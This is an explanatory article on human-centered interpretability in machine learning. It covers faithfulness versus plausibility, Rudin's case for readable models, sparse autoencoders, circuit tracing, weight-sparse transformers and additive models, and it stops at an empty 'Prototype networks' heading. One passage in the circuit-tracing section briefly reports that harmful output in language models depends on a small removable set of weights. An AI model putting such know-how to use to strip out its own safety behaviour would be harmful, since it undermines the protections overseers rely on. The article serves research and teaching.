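# Human-centered interpretability in machine learning: designing models whose workings can be explained in terms people use

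## What human-centered interpretability means

A machine learning model has human-centered interpretability when people can turn the quantities inside it into explanations that suit the task and the reader's knowledge. The idea draws on machine learning, where researchers have built many tools that show how a model reaches an output, and on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, where researchers have studied what people need from a system before they can act on its output. This kind of interpretability matters most when a model's output informs a decision about a person, such as a loan, a course of treatment or a release from custody.

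### A trained model and its internal variables

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that sets them. Suppose a model estimates the price of an apartment from its floor area in square metres, the age of the building in years and the minutes on foot to the nearest station. Between those inputs and the price it computes two intermediate quantities, either of which counts as zero if it comes out negative:

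- h₁ = 2 × area − age − 3 × minutes
- h₂ = age + 2 × minutes − 0.5 × area

The estimate, in thousands of euros, is 50 + 4h₁ − 2h₂. For an apartment of 60 square metres in a 20-year-old building ten minutes from the station, h₁ is 70 and h₂ is 10, so the estimate is 310,000 euros.

Training, rather than a person, set those multipliers. It started from arbitrary values, then repeatedly compared the estimates with real sale prices and adjusted each multiplier in whichever direction reduced the error. The quantities h₁ and h₂ are model variables, which means they are inside the model and help produce its output. An appraiser could recompute the 70 but would have no word for it, because it mixes size, age and location in proportions that no buyer thinks in. Training rewarded only accurate prices, not variables that matched ideas such as "roominess" or "convenience".

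Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the same problem in language models, whose usual training objective does not require internal representations to split into meaningful units. They add that two models can perform identically and differ arbitrarily inside. For example, two apartment models might agree on nearly every price and have no variable in common. Size makes the problem worse, since a language model has thousands of variables where the apartment model has two, and a single unit often encodes several unrelated features. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) discuss this mixing of features, called polysemanticity, in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*.

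A variable means something to people only if someone has described it correctly. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a model variable that helps produce the output and that people can modify to change the output, together with a description of what the variable stands for. The variable h₁ meets the first part of this definition but has no description. A concept can have any level of detail, as long as people recognize it. For example, a domain expert with enough context could tell whether a text contains Mediterranean cuisine or sarcasm.

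### Why the system decided, and why the result matters

In *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, Koch and Fortes Rey (2025) distinguish explainable AI, which is meant to show why a system made a decision, from human-centered explainability, which is meant to show why the result matters to what the user is doing. Their example is an online shop's suggestion engine.

For example, a shop might suggest a third tripod to a shopper who is comparing two, has searched for one that fits in hand luggage, and bought a camera there in March. An explanation of the first sort lists the parameters behind the suggestion: the shopper is browsing on a phone, has visited two photography sites, and owns a recent camera. The human-centered explanation relates the suggestion to the shopper's search: this tripod can carry the new camera's weight, folds shorter than the other two, and costs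 less. The list might help an engineer discover that the engine relies too heavily on the type of phone, but the shopper learns little from it about which tripod to buy. Koch and Fortes Rey expect such detail to tire end users and lower their trust.

They argue that combining the two requires machine learning methods developed with human-centered interpretability in mind, but they leave the most important step of that argument implicit. A shop could produce the second explanation from a table of weights, sizes and prices, without consulting its model. The explanation would be true of the tripod, but the engine might still have recommended the tripod for its profit margin. If the engine contains a variable that stands for "fits equipment the shopper owns", and that variable raised the tripod's score, then the variable supports both explanations, and the shopper gets a useful reason that also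 reflects how the model made the recommendation.

The proposal has little evidence behind it so far. It comes from a position paper whose own demonstration, a gesture-typing application built on a method called algebraic machine learning, was still in progress. The paper also praises an earlier system, MayAI, which develops design ideas together with a designer and whose explanations proved valuable in a realistic study. Those explanations came from a component developed separately, so MayAI is evidence that people value explanations fitted to their task, but not that the model itself has to change. In either case, designers have to decide early what an explanation is for. For example, a shop that never records which items a customer is comparing can't explain a suggestion by comparing it with them.

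### Types of explanation, and how each can fail

Researchers use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use them interchangeably. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, use "interpretability" for how language models work in general and "explainability" for why a model produced a specific output. Their distinction differs from Koch and Fortes Rey's and would put both explanations of the tripod in the same category.

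A model is *interpretable by design* when its structure or training makes specified parts of its computation readable without a separate explanation tool added afterwards. Gao and colleagues propose a test: the model must use the readable parts to compute its output, so that changing them changes the output. A price formula that adds separate amounts for area, age and walking time passes this test. An opaque network paired with a second network that writes captions for its decisions fails, because editing a caption doesn't change the decision. Attention weights, the numbers by which a language model weighs parts of its input, are a harder case. Researchers long treated them as readable by design, until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that claims of inherent interpretability should be verified with the same tests as any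 other explanation.

A *post-hoc explanation* is computed for a model that was trained without regard to being explained. LIME, a widely used method, produces one by varying a single input slightly, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple linear formula to the model's behavior near that input. Reading the amount for floor area off the additive price formula is not post-hoc, because that formula is the model itself.

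*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. If the additive formula assigns 4,000 euros to each square metre, the statement "ten more square metres would add 40,000 euros" is faithful, and anyone can check it by changing the area. Madsen and colleagues turn this check into a definition with two conditions. The predicted change must be within a stated tolerance of the actual change, and the test may use only the kinds of alteration that the model was trained to handle, because its response to unfamiliar kinds of input is extrapolation.

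Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. Better decisions therefore don't prove that explanations are faithful to the model. For most models, there is also no direct way to check faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers use proxies based on different assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

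*Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful to the model. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will usually score well on plausibility, but its text may not describe the model accurately. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell the case of a rule-based pneumonia model whose readable rules lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma. The rules were a faithful but implausible account of the model, which led the researchers to the fault. Hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they tended to do well. An explanation revised until it convinced everyone would have hidden this. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction for the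 model's real reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points to studies in which people often found a language model's explanations persuasive even when its prediction was wrong.

A *contextual explanation* describes what an output means for the user's current task and goals. When a system recommends a tripod, "folds shorter than the two you are comparing" is a contextual explanation, unlike "based on your browsing history." A *relatable explanation* uses cues and categories that its reader already has. An explanation can be contextual without being relatable. For example, the load rating of a particular clamp may determine which tripod to choose but mean nothing to a beginner.

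Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, tested relatable explanations on fake product reviews. Interviews with ten people showed that they judge a review by its experiential detail, coherence and emotional plausibility, and by what the reviewer seems to want. Fake-review detectors are usually explained by highlighting individual words, which fits this way of judging badly because fake and genuine reviews share much of their vocabulary. The researchers wrote the interviewees' cues into prompts for a language model, which then produced explanations in those terms, and 166 participants compared these with word highlights. The worded explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. These results make a good case for relatable wording, but they measure how people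 received the explanations and do not establish faithfulness, which would require that the detector had used the cues mentioned in the explanations.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on what someone wants to do with it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers used the word for several different properties. He sorted these into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. A post-hoc explanation can be informative even when people can't see how the model works, as when a diagnostic model shows a doctor similar past cases.

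Transparency comes in degrees and types. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A further type concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably converges to a unique solution. The apartment model with h₁ and h₂ is simulatable, since the arithmetic takes a minute, but it is not decomposable. A simple form guarantees neither property. A linear model with thousands of inputs has too many calculations for a person to step through, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network could be more transparent. Weights that are easy to read can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes inputs for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.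 Lipton is equally wary of post-hoc explanations. He compares them to college admissions officials attributing decisions to "leadership" or "originality", which often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

Lipton asks authors to say which property they mean by interpretability, while Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ask them to say whose needs they are serving. Under the definition Wortman Vaughan and Wallach adopt, a system is intelligible when its stakeholders can understand and monitor its behavior to the extent their goals require. Which explanation is best therefore depends on who it is for. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what would have to change to get the loan approved, but that answer may be of little use to a data scientist debugging the same model.

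Labels such as "expert" and "end user" are too coarse to describe the people who use explanations. Doctors and patients are both end users of a diagnostic tool, but the doctor has to reconcile its output with clinical expectations, while the patient may want to explain a decision to family. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge may be formal (learned from codified theory), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from lived experience). Each kind may concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings of the decision. The researchers used this grid to code 58 papers on interpretability. The table gives an example for each cell and the number of papers that mentioned people with that knowledge.

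| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | mathematics of training (15) | familiarity with standard toolkits (23) | tricks of the trade (2) |
| Data domain | medical theory, case law (19) | practice with related devices or software (17) | memories of similar events (12) |
| Milieu | theories of how institutions treat groups (4) | everyday use of virtual assistants (10) | values and lived experience (13) |

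Needs form a hierarchy with two long-term goals at the top, understanding the model and trusting it. Seven objectives come next, including debugging the model, justifying a decision to somebody else, and contesting one. Concrete tasks are at the bottom, and a single task can serve several objectives. For example, spotting discriminatory behavior helps an applicant challenge a refusal and helps a loan officer decide how much weight to give the model. Debugging and justification each appeared in 21 of the 58 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and learning how a system uses one's own data in six. The imbalance is probably larger in the wider field, because Suresh and colleagues left out papers that introduced a technique without discussing its users.

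Loan decisions show why the grid includes the milieu. An explanation might describe the model's components or skewed patterns in its training data. Suresh and colleagues would call it incomplete if it left out how the skew arose, for example through redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighborhoods. Probably not every applicant wants that history, but an activist or a regulator might need it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state their intended audience and the decisions they mean to support.

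### Three demands

A model that claims human-centered interpretability has to meet three demands:

1. The variables in the explanation do the work of producing the output.
2. The labels on those variables are true.
3. A given person can use the result for a given purpose.

Madsen and colleagues define the first two precisely. Variables count as contributing to a prediction only if they are part of the computation and the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone alters them in ways that training supports. The researchers also require the named variables to account for a stated fraction of each prediction, and the remainder, called the residual, to be reported openly.

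An explanation can pass every causal test without its labels being true. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" tracks sports but also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation still correctly predicts how altering the variable will change the output. But if a model that screens job applications used such a variable, someone reading the label would conclude that gender had played no part. This fault, in which a concept variable carries information beyond what its label describes, is called leakage.

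*XALIGN* (2026) holds that faithfulness and stability are necessary but do not guarantee an explanation that people can act on, and an experiment that Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ran with colleagues supports this. Laypeople recruited online predicted apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model as a black box, and others saw it as a linear formula with its weights. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's output, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than anyone else did. Although the displayed weights were the ones the model used, participants who could see them were worse at noticing when it had made a sizable mistake, probably because they had too much information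 to take in.

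## Reverse-engineering a trained network compared with designing a readable one

To get readable variables from a neural network, people can either train it as usual and then work out what its internal quantities do, or constrain it so that chosen quantities are readable from the start. Mechanistic interpretability takes the first approach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior, and notes that people design how a model learns but do not specify what it learns.

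### How reverse-engineering works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and a block of units called neurons transforms each list separately. At the end, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. These activations are all model variables, but they come without descriptions.

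The probe, the oldest of the common tools, is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a finished model's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, probes were most popular in 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a given layer. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Suppose someone trains a probe to predict whether a building has a lift from h₁ and h₂, the two variables of the apartment model. Lifts are rarer in old buildings and age feeds into both variables, so the probe would probably do quite well. But the model never received any information about lifts, and installing one would not change its estimate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, cites experiments in which probes accurately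 recovered linguistic information even from randomized representations. Stricter kinds of probing rule out some of these false discoveries, but in the team's view they still don't establish that the model uses the information.

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this limit. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space of activations, with only a few active at a time. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

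x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z is how strongly that direction is active. In the standard version, training minimizes the squared difference between x and the sum, plus a penalty on the size of the z's that pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a particular z is highest and label it. They have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states this way.

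A sensible label does not show that the model computes with that direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt the usual evidence. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most frequent ones. The fourth, which always activates exactly the same number of features, recovered 43%.

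No such answer key exists for a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones. In the restricted versions, they fixed the feature directions at random values, kept the directions close to random starting points, or randomly fixed the patterns that decide when each feature activates. On activations from real language models, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's behavior. The mildest restriction let each direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which still allows a good deal of learning. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the tests than against SAE features themselves, because they show that a high score is weak evidence that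 an SAE has found the model's own units.

Features alone also don't explain how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that follows these links for one prompt at a time:

1. Train a substitute for the model's neuron blocks. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, receives the same input as the blocks and learns to reproduce their output through features that are rarely active. An SAE, by contrast, only rewrites activations. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the largest substitute had 30 million features.
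2. Run the original model on the prompt, hold its attention patterns fixed, and add correction terms so that the substitute matches its activations exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
4. Remove the parts that matter least. The default settings cut the number of features and other nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the explained behavior.
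5. Suppress or amplify features in the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

For example, the researchers gave a model the name of an invented organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an open bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position. Those features then led to one that promotes "DAG".

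In a smaller test model, suppressing one feature changed later features roughly as the graphs predicted, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But without the correction terms, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest ones. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graphs also don't show what produced those patterns. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)" but did not show how the model had picked 1945. On a garbled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes over the garbled text were correction terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

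A substitute model can match a network's activations without matching its mechanism. *Circuit Tracing* gives an example in which a simpler substitute, with one transcoder per layer, showed a seven-step chain between Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into first-layer features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the substitute replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step shortcuts that reproduced the right behavior but hid the actual steps.

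### The case for design, and the objections

The case for building readable models is older than most of these tools. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should use models they can read rather than add explanations to ones they can't. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that approximates the first.

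Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise people could use it in place of the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Even an explanation that agrees closely with the model can mislead. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin would call such results summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

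Rudin's argument works well against imitations that claim to describe a whole model. It is weaker against partial accounts, which can be true of what they cover. If suppressing a feature in the original model reliably changes the output as predicted, that finding holds even if other features remain unexplained. Circuit tracing draws its graphs from a substitute model, so her objection applies to them, but the final step tests the graphs on the original.

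Another of Rudin's premises is that people need not give up accuracy to get a readable model. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. A machine learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model with just three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
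- anyone with more than three priors

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false predictions. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

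This evidence comes mostly from structured data, which means tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin limits her strongest claim to such data, though she thinks designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She also concedes that readable models are often hard to compute, require subject experts, and give companies less to sell. Text has no such columns, so the premise needs separate support for language models. The best support so far is probably Steerling-8B, a model built around named concepts. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

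The Guide Labs team adds that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't encourage a model to form variables that match human concepts or to write out reasoning that matches its computation. Researchers who use post-hoc tools are then searching for structure that training did nothing to encourage.

A model can form readable variables even when nobody designs them in. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2015 and 2016 that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and negation in networks trained without labels for them. Researchers have since found more readable features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the approximate sum, while others work like a lookup table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Another set of features promotes declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress that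 set, so the model treats questions about Michael Jordan differently from questions about an invented Michael Batkin. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the finding that the model uses similar circuits to process the same prompt in three languages.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have replicated and extended the method, according to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, cite 2026 research showing that harmful output in ordinary language models depends on a small set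 of weights that people can remove.

These models contain readable variables even though none was built to be read, so the strong version of the Guide Labs premise, that ordinary training leaves nothing readable behind, is false. But ordinary training can't be relied on to produce a variable for the particular concept an explanation needs, so a weaker version of the premise holds. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found only narrower features, each active on some of the prompts. Similarly, someone who needs to know whether a loan model considered an applicant's job history can't assume that training produced a matching variable.

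The Guide Labs team's last premise is that equally accurate models can differ inside, so their explanations for the same output can contradict each other. In a city where old buildings are mostly far from stations, one model might lower its apartment price estimates for a building's age and another for its distance from a station, yet both could produce nearly the same estimates. An owner who asks why an estimate is low would get a different answer from each model, and might act differently as a result. Even a faithful explanation therefore depends on which model training happened to produce. To address this, Guide Labs fixes the list of concepts, and the way each concept's contribution enters the output, before training.

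Multiplicity may not matter much to the owner, though. One particular model produced the estimate, so a faithful account of that model answers the owner's question, whatever another model would have done. Multiplicity matters more to someone who wants to learn from the explanation what drives apartment prices. For that person, a shared vocabulary is only a partial remedy, because both apartment models could be plain additive formulas over the same named inputs and still weight age and walking distance differently. It does remove one source of disagreement. The Guide Labs team notes that SAEs trained from different random starting points produce different sets of features, so two teams can end up with different vocabularies for the same model.

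### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

The Guide Labs team defines a model as inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. Nativeness, agreement and validity ensure that an explanation is right about causes. Interpretation ensures that its descriptions are true, and coverage ensures that it accounts for enough of the output. The apartment model can illustrate how each condition fails. It estimated 310,000 euros for the 60-square-metre apartment in a 20-year-old building ten minutes from the station.

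1. *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. The lift probe breaks this condition, since its score plays no part in the price.
2. *Agreement*: the explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If Δℓ is the actual change in the output, Δ̂ℓ the change predicted from the explanation alone, and ξ a chosen tolerance, then |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ. At 60 square metres, each extra square metre adds 9,000 euros, so an explanation based on that rate predicts 360,000 euros for 40 more. The model adds only 340,000, because h₂ reaches zero at 80 square metres and stays there. With a tolerance of 10,000 euros, the explanation fails.
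3. *Validity*: the changes used to test the explanation are of a kind that training prepared the model for. Someone might try to measure the contribution of floor area by setting it to zero. The estimate then becomes minus 30,000 euros, which reveals only how the formula behaves on apartments that can't exist.
4. *Interpretation*: the description of each variable is accurate. Calling h₁ "roominess" breaks this condition, because the same rooms score lower if they are farther from the station. Leakage breaks it too.
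5. *Coverage*: the named variables together account for at least a chosen fraction ζ of the prediction. Suppose another model's only named variable is "has a balcony", and it supplies 5,000 of the 310,000 euros. The explanation could be exact about the balcony and leave nearly the whole price unexplained.

A designer can guarantee some of this in advance. If a model's output is a plain sum of concept contributions, those contributions are part of the computation itself and agreement is exact (ξ = 0). No architecture can guarantee that the labels are true. Establishing that takes annotated data and then a check by people. The definition also sets no values for ξ and ζ, so a model could meet it with thresholds so loose that the explanation is useless. The Guide Labs team says the guarantee covers specified questions about the output and does not make every neuron or attention head understandable.

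### Weight-sparse transformers

A line of research from OpenAI combines reverse-engineering with design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) designed networks to be readable by researchers tracing circuits. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights, the multipliers on connections between units, to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then have only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

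The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could still do it when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predict text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task.

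The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit for closing lists detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far to estimate how deeply the current list is nested. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because the researchers made this prediction before they saw the failure, it is stronger evidence for their account of the circuit than a diagram would be.

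Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They have not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match frontier models. To partly get around these limits, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed a sparse model's "quote type" variable and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark.

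The method for finding circuits has a flaw that matters for all these results. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on short stories and also found smaller circuits in most cases. He then tried a nonsense task in which a sentence about a man should end in "is" and one about a woman in "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned it. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people named in a sentence. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences that named a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, though the full model gave the correct word a probability of 81% in those cases. He suspects that freezing unused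 units at zero, rather than at their averages, made the problem worse. He concludes that the search is at fault and that his results provide little evidence about sparse training.

Two later studies avoid some of this trouble by examining individual units without searching for a circuit first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set single nonzero weights to zero and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. A weight counted as interpretable only if, on ten fresh samples of text, its rule captured at least 75% of the weight's effect in the places it picked out and left no more than 25% elsewhere. In the OpenAI model 15% of the weights passed, and in Drori's sparse model 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes this test.

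*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer, of which only eight can be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 sampled neurons, then used it to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicts the stories equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match that dense model. Unlike other language models, it has known units against which reverse-engineering tools can be tested. An SAE trained on one layer found directions with an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which imitates the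 layer's computation, reached 0.71.

Of the five conditions, OpenAI's models fully meet only nativeness, since the explanations refer to the model's own neurons and connections. The bracket circuit passed a demanding test of agreement, but Drori's results show that a circuit found by the same kind of search can predict wrong answers where the model gives right ones. The models don't meet validity, because the search freezes most of their units and so creates states that never occurred in training. They meet interpretation only partly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues report that some nodes in the string circuit keep the same meaning across all the training text and others don't. Coverage is also narrow, because the circuits explain 20 small tasks rather than a stated share of the model's overall predictions.

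The missing conditions reflect what the models were for. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the research, describes interpretable pretraining as a downside the team accepted because it makes the circuits clean. The team labeled the units after training, once it had found out what they did. A programmer could probably follow the string-closing circuit from those labels, but nobody chose the concepts with a user's question in mind.

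## Models simple or structured enough to read directly

Designers can also make a model readable by restricting its form before training. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, defines an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. Training then searches for an accurate model that obeys them. For example, a designer might require that each input affect the output separately, or that the model decide by comparing new cases with stored ones.

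### Additive models and point scores

A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, and each f is a curve that training fits to one input. In a linear model each f is a straight line, whereas an additive model could learn that risk stays flat until age 60 and then climbs. When the model predicts a price, the score is the price. When it predicts whether something will happen, the score is the log-odds, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

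Suppose such a model estimates the risk of death for a 70-year-old pneumonia patient who is breathing rapidly and has asthma. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Part of the score | Log-odds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.5 | |
| Age 70 | +0.8 | 4 |
| Rapid breathing | +0.6 | 3 |
| Asthma | −0.4 | −2 |
| Total | −1.5 | 5 |

A score of −1.5 means a risk of about 18%. Without the asthma term the score would be −1.1 and the risk about 25%, so a doctor can see from the table that this model treats asthma as protective.

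The last column converts the same calculation to points, each worth 0.2 log-odds. A user adds up the points and looks up the total on a card, where 5 points means 18% and 7 points means 25%. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach mention point systems simple enough for a decision maker to memorize and apply on the spot, perhaps without pencil and paper. However, point scores are coarse. If the card has one bracket for ages 65 to 80, everyone in it gets the same points for age, and a patient's predicted risk jumps on the birthday that moves them into the next bracket.

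The best-known test of additive models used the same pneumonia records that produced the misleading asthma rule. In the 1990s, the researchers had trained neural networks on these records that predicted deaths more accurately than simpler models. They decided against using the networks on patients because the networks might have learned the asthma pattern and others that nobody had noticed. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with an additive model that also had terms for some pairs of inputs, trained and tested on data from 14,199 patients. It gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived about 86% of the time, slightly more often than a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or logistic regression did.

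Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got faster care. Since asthma had its own term, an expert could delete or redraw it without changing the rest of the model. Removing the asthma column and retraining would be less safe, because inputs that tend to accompany asthma could take over its effect. Setting the term to zero only makes the model treat asthma patients like everyone else. Neither repair reveals their true risk, because the records can't show what happens when they wait for care.

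The curves can also mislead because they depend partly on the training algorithm. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) found that different algorithms produced additive models of similar accuracy that showed different patterns in the same data. In the same way, two equally accurate apartment models could weight age and walking distance differently.

Additive models also miss effects that depend on combinations. If a drug helps the young and harms the old, separate curves for drug and age can't show it. Designers can add a term for the pair, but the reader then has to interpret a two-dimensional map. Some single curves are also harder to read than others. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) found that the number of kinks, where a curve changes direction, accounted for most of the variation in people's ratings of the mental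 effort needed to read them. A model with dozens of jagged curves may overload its readers, much as the visible weights did in the apartment-price experiment.

Rudin's examples suggested that models of this form lose very little accuracy on tabular data, and a newer comparison supports her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven other common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

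Less readable models have improved, though. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a neural network on millions of artificial tables. The network beat carefully tuned boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Méndez, Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja (2026), in *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines*, compared methods on 29 tabular datasets with 50 to 2,000 training examples. The boosted-tree method XGBoost came first overall, but its typical lead over their own rule-like method was under 0.02 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The comparison didn't include additive models. On many tables a readable model probably loses little accuracy, but a team can only find out how much it loses on its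 own data by training both kinds of model.

### Prototype networks

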